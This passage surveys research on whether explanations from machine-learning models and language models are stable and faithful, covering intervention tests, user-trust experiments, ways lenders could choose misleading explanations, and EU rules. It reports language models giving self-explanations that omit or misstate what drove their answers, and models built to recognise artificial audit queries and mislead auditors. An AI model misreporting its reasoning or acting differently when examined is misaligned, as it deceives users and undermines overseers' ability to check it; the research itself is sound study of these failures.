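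In one experiment, a model that had learned to imitate flips of named coins, each with its own probability of heads, had to state those probabilities. After the model was trained on its descriptions, the $R^2$ between stated probabilities and simulated flips (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for coins held back from this training. In another experiment, the model described which requests it would refuse, and a second model's success rate at predicting refusals from these descriptions rose from 36% to 92%.

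When Pres and colleagues changed the behaviour instead, the model's failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. A description can therefore become accurate because the model has learned to follow it. Such a description describes the retrained model better but doesn't explain why the original model behaved as it did.

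## Whether a consistent explanation is a faithful one

Training a model to explain itself consistently is a gain for anyone who relies on the explanations only if consistent explanations are more likely to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed the tests that researchers used for faithfulness and found three assumptions behind them:

- **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
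- **Prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

The model assumption fails in the earlier example of a bank whose two models make the same decision on every applicant but weigh gender, income and taxes differently. Stability tests rely on the prediction assumption.

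### The argument from similar inputs

Let $R(x)$ be a true account of what produced the output at $x$, in the same format as the explanation $E(x)$. If $D$ is a distance, the explanation's error is $e(x) = D(E(x), R(x))$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$D(E(x), E(x')) \le e(x) + D(R(x), R(x')) + e(x')$$

If the prediction assumption holds, the middle term is small for similar inputs with similar outputs. If the explanations of two such inputs are far apart, their combined error must then be large.

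Alice's case involved only one computation, so the middle term is zero, yet her two top-three lists share no factors. Whatever the true top three factors are, at least one of the lists must omit two or more of them.

The inequality does not guarantee that consistent explanations are faithful. If two explanations are identical, the left side is zero and the errors can be any size, since both explanations can be wrong in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider the assumption better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. One suitable pair of inputs is enough to disprove it, but proving it would require checking a very large number.

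For two different inputs, the argument also depends on the assumption that similar decisions imply similar reasoning. That assumption is false for the max function, which can give the same output for both inputs even when a different feature determines it in each.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, nevertheless defend robustness as a way to reach faithful explanations. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers could say that the neuron detects doctors, which would suggest a bias, or that it detects men, which would not. Both explanations fit every sentence that resembles the training data.

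Lee and colleagues want explanations that also hold for unfamiliar inputs, which is a much stronger requirement than giving the same explanation after a small edit. For instance, a sentence about a female doctor could distinguish between the two explanations of the neuron. They also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, because both explanations are reproducible and we can choose between them only by testing where their predictions differ.

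### Stable explanations that are unfaithful

A method that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but violates the prediction assumption, which also requires explanations to differ when the model's decisions do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a similar requirement by changing the model so drastically that a faithful explanation would have to change too.

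One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. Another trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps, and maps that combine this method with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

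The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the map.

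Guided backpropagation maps were much more stable than gradient maps in the random-noise test by Dombrowski and colleagues, but of the two methods, only guided backpropagation failed the sanity checks. The sanity checks used different networks and images.

Saliency maps do not always fail the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the relevant object and differed from the maps of an untrained network. When an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything.

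Self-explanations can also be stable without being faithful. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, researchers at the bank BNY asked language models for the three factors that most influenced a decision. When the models could name the factors in their own words, repeating the query changed an average of 92.9% of the three positions. Requiring the models to choose from a fixed list of names reduced this to 23.5%, partly because synonyms no longer counted as changes.

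But when the models used the fixed names to explain their choice of a financial adviser, 57.6% of the responses left out a factor that scored higher on an intervention test than at least one factor they named. The researchers do not report these scores for the free-text explanations, so we cannot tell whether or how the fixed names affected faithfulness.

How much stability tells us about faithfulness depends on how often unfaithful explanations are stable too. If $F$ means that an explanation is faithful and $S$ that it is stable, Bayes' rule gives

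$$\frac{P(F \mid S)}{P(\text{not } F \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S \mid \text{not } F)} \cdot \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones are stable. Learning that an explanation is stable then raises the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 60%. If a new prompt format makes 95% of both kinds stable, learning that an explanation is stable leaves that probability at 50%. Anything that stabilises explanations whether or not they are faithful, such as a fixed random seed, makes stability less informative. In Teofili and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT-5's rankings were much more stable than Claude's but no more faithful.

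### Changed explanations that may be faithful

If a harmless change to a prompt alters how a model reaches its answer, a faithful explanation has to change as well. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for such hidden changes in 50 language models. They divided each model's score for the correct answer into interactions, which are the extra effects of words that appear together. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word does alone. The interaction for a set of words $S$ is

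$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible and a mask covers the rest. If the score is 2 when both "green" and "hand" are visible and 0 otherwise, their interaction is 2.

The researchers put each multiple-choice question into five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They called an interaction unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the model chose the same answer under two templates, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable. Most were also unstable across the full datasets.

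If interactions describe the model's reasoning, an explanation that stayed the same across these templates would miss a real change. But interactions add up to the model's score, so some must change when the model chooses the same answer with a very different probability. Qin and colleagues argue that interactions are faithful because they reproduce the model's score for every masked version of the question. The formula would do that for any table of numbers, so the match doesn't show that the model reasons by combining words in this way. The masked questions are also off-distribution inputs.

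The formula can also magnify small changes in the scores. An interaction among $k$ words combines $2^k$ scores. If each score shifts by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction shifts by about $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $16\sigma$ for eight. Qin and colleagues did find that interactions among many words were the least stable. Their procedure also includes a second type of interaction and favours solutions with only a few large effects, which may reduce the magnification.

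The study therefore shows that a model's answer can stay the same while the way it responds to parts of the question changes, but it does not show how much the model's reasoning changed. Szeider's experiment leaves a similar doubt, because the models' ratings of their own state may have reflected a real change in processing.

### Stability and self-consistency

Stability compares one explanation with another. Self-consistency compares an explanation with the answer it is meant to explain. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed in 2024, measures self-consistency in three steps:

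1. Calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the model's answer.
2. Calculate how much each word of the input contributed to the text of the explanation.
3. Measure how similar the two sets of scores are.

SHAP needs so many queries that the original study covered only about 100 examples. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients instead, which let them analyse more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answered four sets of multiple-choice questions.

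The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the word scores for the answer and those for each explanation. On one set of common-sense questions, with word scores from LIME, the correlation averaged 0.05 for the larger model's least self-consistent explanation and 0.32 for its most self-consistent. With integrated gradients, the averages were 0.34 and 0.49.

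LIME's sampling noise could account for much of its wider gap. For an input of 50 words, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the highest and lowest of five such correlations would differ by about 0.33 on average. Integrated gradients involves no sampling, but chance differences between the five texts could still contribute to its smaller gap.

Self-consistency was almost unrelated to accuracy. On the same questions, the larger model's average correlation with LIME was 0.186 for correct answers and 0.182 for wrong ones. Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer their more self-consistent explanations. The gains carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other, so a claim of self-consistency has to specify the attribution method.

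An explanation can be stable without being self-consistent. Suppose a model refuses loans because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanations always cite income. The explanations are stable, but they and the answers depend on different parts of the application.

Self-consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose a model refuses an application because the applicant is a woman and then writes, "The fact that the applicant is a woman played no part." CC-SHAP could give this false statement a high score because the word "woman" in the application influenced both the answer and the explanation. It measures which words influenced the explanation, not whether the explanation is true.

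### Testing the factors that an explanation names

An intervention test checks the content of an explanation more directly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a language model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. One difficulty is that an explanation that mentions everything will always include whatever mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* analyzes 75 models to examine this conflict between brevity and completeness, and how far models can game such measures.

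*Necessary or Sufficient?* limits the problem by allowing only three factors. The researchers gave eight models or model settings two tasks. In one, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules.

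The study scores each factor's influence by necessity and sufficiency. The necessity score is the share of trials in which changing that factor alone changes the decision. The sufficiency score is the share in which the decision stays the same when the researchers keep that factor and hide the others. They always leave the pool of advisers, or the harmless part of the prompt, in place.

A factor's necessity and sufficiency can differ sharply. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone with either low income or missed payments. For an applicant with both problems, each factor has a sufficiency of 1 because it is enough for a refusal, and a necessity of 0 because fixing it alone would not change the decision. If the bank instead refuses only applicants with both problems, each factor has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. A test of necessity alone would wrongly reject a correct explanation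 in the first case.

The table shows the average correlation between the order in which a model listed its three factors and their measured influence. Random orders would give an average of 0.

| Model | Adviser, necessity | Adviser, sufficiency | Prompt risk, necessity | Prompt risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
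| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

All the correlations are positive, so the explanations contain some information about what influenced the decisions. But the 57.6% figure shows that they often leave out important factors. In the adviser task, the average necessity was 0.73 for the first factor a model named, 0.58 for the second and 0.48 for the third. The strongest factor the model didn't name averaged 0.70.

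The 57.6% reflects a strict standard. If all 18 features had different scores, a random choice of three would leave out a feature stronger than at least one of those chosen in 815 of 816 cases. Noise also inflates the figure, because the test compares the highest score among the 15 features left out with the lowest among the three named, and each score is based on only three trials. In the prompt task, the rate was 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency, but some prompts contained only three risks, so a model that named all three could leave nothing out.

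A control experiment with Opus and Haiku suggests that some of the influence measured in the main experiment was only sensitivity to wording. When the researchers replaced a risky passage with another of the same type, the risk rating changed in about 31% of trials, whether the models had ranked that risk first, second or third. In the main experiment, deleting the third-ranked risk changed the rating in only 22% of trials. The replacement may sometimes have been more or less serious than the original, but the comparison gives little reason to trust that the third-ranked risk influenced the rating.

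With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 got better at choosing factors but not consistently better at ranking them. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with high reasoning. The correlation between its rankings and necessity peaked at medium reasoning.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 language models on seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. For each question, they chose a similar record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for the second record, both with and without its explanation of the first answer. The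 measure is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. They removed 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 34.7%.

Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, over 7,000 pairs of records. Part of the error came from models answering the same question differently on different occasions. This inconsistency would have limited a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B to 77.8%, but the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so most of its shortfall had another cause.

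Much of the benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Within each family of models, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original gain. Self-explanations had a small advantage in all five families, which suggests that they contain something explanations from unrelated models lack.

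Explanations also reduced the predictors' bias toward predicting that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. An explanation that merely sounded confident might produce some of this improvement.

The averages also don't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

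Mayne and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording of the prompt by testing Qwen3-32B on three datasets with their original prompt and two variants. The scores were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, and the differences are within the margin of error. The explanations were therefore about equally useful on average, but a model could give different reasons under each prompt and still get these scores.

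Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Their measure, SCSuff, has the model itself generate alternative inputs that fit the explanation. They prove that the result can depend on which inputs count as possible.

Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who both earn less than 20,000 and have no savings, but its explanation mentions only income. If 95% of people on low incomes have no savings, the explanation accounts for 95% of decisions about them. In a population where half of people on low incomes have savings, it accounts for only half of those decisions.

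Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. Where both methods applied, their results agreed with those from targeted changes to the input. Because the model generates the alternative inputs, the method measures sufficiency on those inputs, which may differ from the ones the model receives in use.

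### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests which alter the input depend on Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions, none of which holds for language models. A model can give different answers to the same input, which undermines the model assumption. Tiny changes in wording can alter its answer, which undermines the prediction assumption. A model can also rely on general knowledge instead of the text, and some models still classify the sentiment of a review after researchers remove every word that expresses it. An altered text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or responds to some artificial pattern.

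Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* how much the method of altering a text can matter. They keep the 20% of words that an attribution method ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other texts. They then check how often the kept words preserve the prediction better than the same number of randomly chosen words.

In one worked example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 and an empty text at 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve 0.22 of that difference, or 79%. When other words replace the deleted ones, the score is 0.61 and the share falls to 39%.

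In one experiment, Llama 3.2 was used to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The words with the highest attention weights beat random selections 86.4% of the time when words were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced. For a Qwen model on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. In 5 of 28 such comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether there was positive evidence of faithfulness. These experiments tested feature attributions, but the same problem applies to self-explanations when a test deletes words.

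The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a single intervention, but better designs can answer much of it. Repeated trials measure how much the answers vary when nothing is changed. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by using real records, and Basu and Chakraborty use several alteration methods and a random baseline. An intervention test also doesn't depend on the assumption that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. If an explanation implies that a higher income would have changed the decision, the experimenter can raise the income and check whether the decision changes.

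Models can rely on general knowledge, but that doesn't invalidate the test either. If a model's explanation is that the word "gorgeous" decided its answer, but removing the word doesn't change the answer, the explanation may well be wrong, an interpretation Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. The exception is a decision with several sufficient reasons, as in the example of low income and missed payments.

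The objection still partly holds, because all these tests use only inputs and outputs, and different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. If a model passes, its explanation is a useful account of what its decision depends on, but may not describe how it reached that decision.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Stability tests and intervention tests measure different things, so each of the four combinations of results supports a different conclusion. The table applies when the decision stayed the same, the experimenter measured the noise floor, and every version of the explanation went through the intervention test on its own input.

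| Explanation | Intervention test | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Passed | The decision depends on the named factors in the way the explanation implies, at least for the changes tested. |
| Stable | Failed | The explanation is probably unfaithful, and its stability is no reason to trust it. |
| Unstable | Passed | The explanations may describe different parts of the same decision, or the model may rely on different factors in each case. |
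| Unstable | Failed | At least some of the explanations are probably unfaithful, and chance may determine which one a user receives. |

When unstable explanations pass a faithfulness test, it helps to check whether the input changed. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant only because she has both a low income and high debts. It gives income as the reason on one run and debt on the next. Changing either factor would reverse the decision, so both explanations are accurate but incomplete, and the bank should give her both reasons. If the explanations are for different inputs, the experimenter can test each factor on both inputs. If income affects only the first decision and debt only the second, the model's reliance on them has changed, and an explanation that named the same factor both times would have been wrong for one of the inputs.

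An explanation that fails one intervention test needs a second before anyone rejects it. If changing the cited factor has no effect, the decision may have had several sufficient reasons, which the experimenter can check by keeping that factor and hiding the others. If the explanation fails again and is stable, asking the model again will probably produce the same answer. If it is unstable, another version may pass, but the user has to run the intervention test on each version to find out which.

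## Evidence from practice: practitioners, users and auditors

Data scientists often run several methods to explain a prediction and get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for half an hour each. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradient maps in their daily work, and 22 almost always applied more than one to the same prediction. The widely quoted figure of 84% comes from the 21 who said they had often encountered disagreements between methods.

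Elangovan and Ting cite the figure as the result of "a large practitioner study", but the study had 25 interviewees, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The figure also concerns disagreement between methods that may measure different things, not instability in a single method.

The interviewees judged whether explanations disagreed by looking at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal, and would have trusted the prediction only if given the first explanation. The interviewees didn't count different scores as disagreement, and 24 of them said that scores from different methods aren't comparable.

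Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. They gave the sampling methods enough samples that adding more made little difference, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement between methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of the picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

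### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to compare pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on and why. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%.

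About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were about which explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours the more plausible explanation. If a model relies on race, people may reject the explanation that reveals this because it looks wrong to them.

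Participants also described how they resolved disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's figure of 86% for responses showing arbitrary rules or no solution appears to refer to 12 of these 14 people.

### How explanations affect trust and decisions

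Visible contradictions in an explanation can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious language model that was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that put the share at about half.

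Most participants accepted the wrong answer even when its explanation contained a contradiction. The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so other differences between the questions may have affected the comparison. The study can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept correct answers, because no correct answer came with a contradictory explanation.

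In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 participants to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. To create disagreement, they also showed some participants a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it. These participants followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the first model's explanation, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, they must also have rejected more of the first model's correct verdicts. Seeing evidence for and against from a single model was less effective than seeing a second model disagree.

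Other experiments show that explanations can easily create unjustified trust. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then wrote sets of simple rules that reproduced at least 97% of its predictions. Such rules could do this without mentioning race or gender because other features carry much of the same information. They divided 41 law students into four groups and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

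| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Rules without race, gender or that history | 70% |
| Rules with that history but without race or gender | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

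An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a study that used a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly worse than predicting that everyone passes. Some of the 83 participants saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. Others also saw accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and the results of similar candidates. This information was correct but had no bearing on how the model made its predictions.

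Participants who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also rated the model more trustworthy than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 noticed a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

For language models, *When AI Persuades* (2026) compared explanations of correct answers with persuasive explanations of wrong ones. The 205 participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they said they had relied on the explanation, which was about 65% of the time, the averages were 4.59 and 4.53, so the explanations gave them almost no help in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

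None of these experiments showed people several explanations of the same decision from the same method, so they measure the effect of instability only indirectly. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that teachers were less forgiving of inconsistency in AI systems than in human teaching assistants. If users treat inconsistency as a warning, developers who make explanations more consistent but no more faithful remove that warning.

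### Who gains from choosing the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast engineers debugging their own model, who all want the most informative explanation, with a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who might sue. The bank is better off with an explanation that nobody can contest. They argue that post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the decision, can't serve their legal purpose in situations like the bank's.

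Their argument applies even if the bank doesn't tamper with its model. The bank has to choose an explanation method, its settings, the model and often a set of reference data, and each choice usually has several defensible options. In one of their examples, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

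An invented example shows how much the reference data can matter. Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands, plus 10 points for men. A woman who earns 20,000 scores 20. Men and women both earn 30,000 on average, and half of all applicants are men.

| Reference data for SHAP | Average score | Due to her income | Due to her gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | −10 | −5 |
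| Women only | 30 | −10 | 0 |

Both calculations are correct, and the lender could defend the second by saying it compares her with similar people. But the second completely hides the discrimination every time anyone repeats it.

When SHAP uses random sampling, the lender can also choose among runs. If each run has a 30% chance of leaving an awkward factor out of the top three, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five runs will leave it out. The lender can keep that run's random seed and present the result as reproducible.

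A vendor or researcher can gain by reporting only one attribution method. Elangovan and Ting point out that because the stability rankings in their X-ray experiment reversed between methods, someone could publish the favourable result for a network and omit the other. They want regulators to require companies to name the attribution method for a medical device and to revalidate the device if the method changes. Otherwise, a regulator might review one kind of heat map while hospitals use another.

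### What an auditor can do instead

One response is to give an independent examiner access to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that if the examiner can only submit queries, the provider's explanations add nothing. The examiner can use queries to check whether the explanations fit the decisions, but can also use them to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on independently collected records.

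An examiner who also has the source code and training data can rule out crude manipulation and retrain the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues argue that this still won't identify the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Several explanations can be accurate in different ways, but an intervention test can still show that others are wrong.

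Auditors can also compute explanations themselves, so the provider no longer chooses the method or reference data. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care about who designs the tests. The provider still controls the model, and a model built to recognise artificial queries can mislead an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP. Such a model could also mislead an auditor who tests it directly if the test records look artificial, so auditors need realistic data for both approaches.

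Tests of outcomes work best for patterns across many people. They may show that a lender rejects too many women without showing why it rejected a particular woman. A counterfactual explanation is useful to her because an intervention test can check it. But it can still be selective, since the lender may tell her what income would have secured the loan but not that being a man would have secured it too.

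Letting recipients ask their own questions may help with this. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six law students explore different explanations of the bail model, for instance by race, only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show how well this works in general.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion would have to ban opaque models for those decisions and require simpler ones. They expect simple models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no research testing this when the parties' interests conflict.

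### What the rules require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, and Bordt and colleagues note that recitals lack the binding force of the articles. In 2022 they expected the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the law requires.

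In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

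Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of the EU AI Act and found that it required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but created no general duty to explain. The final Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its main elements and of the role that certain high-risk systems played in it.

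Neither law requires explanations to be stable. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and to perform consistently, but it does not specifically extend this requirement to their explanations. The court's phrase about principles "actually applied" is closer to a requirement of faithfulness. A lender that gave stable but false reasons would violate that requirement, and one whose stated reasons changed with the random seed might struggle to meet it.

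Elangovan and Ting write that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for medical devices requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk but offers no way to resolve disagreements between attribution methods. However, the document they cite contains only non-binding recommendations on how manufacturers should plan changes to AI software. They also describe a framework that FDA-affiliated researchers proposed in 2025, which is closer to a stability standard but is not a condition for approval. It evaluates whether explanations stay consistent under small changes to the input, as well as their plausibility, fidelity to the model and usefulness to clinicians.

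### Manipulation outside the laboratory

The manipulated explanations in the experiments above are all the work of researchers, not of companies deceiving their customers or auditors.

A lack of public cases of manipulated explanations would be weak evidence that companies behave honestly. A refused applicant usually sees one explanation of one decision and can't query the model to check it. A company can also get a convenient explanation by choosing among accepted methods and reference data, which leaves no altered model for an investigator to find. Even an auditor who noticed such a choice would struggle to prove that the company meant to deceive.
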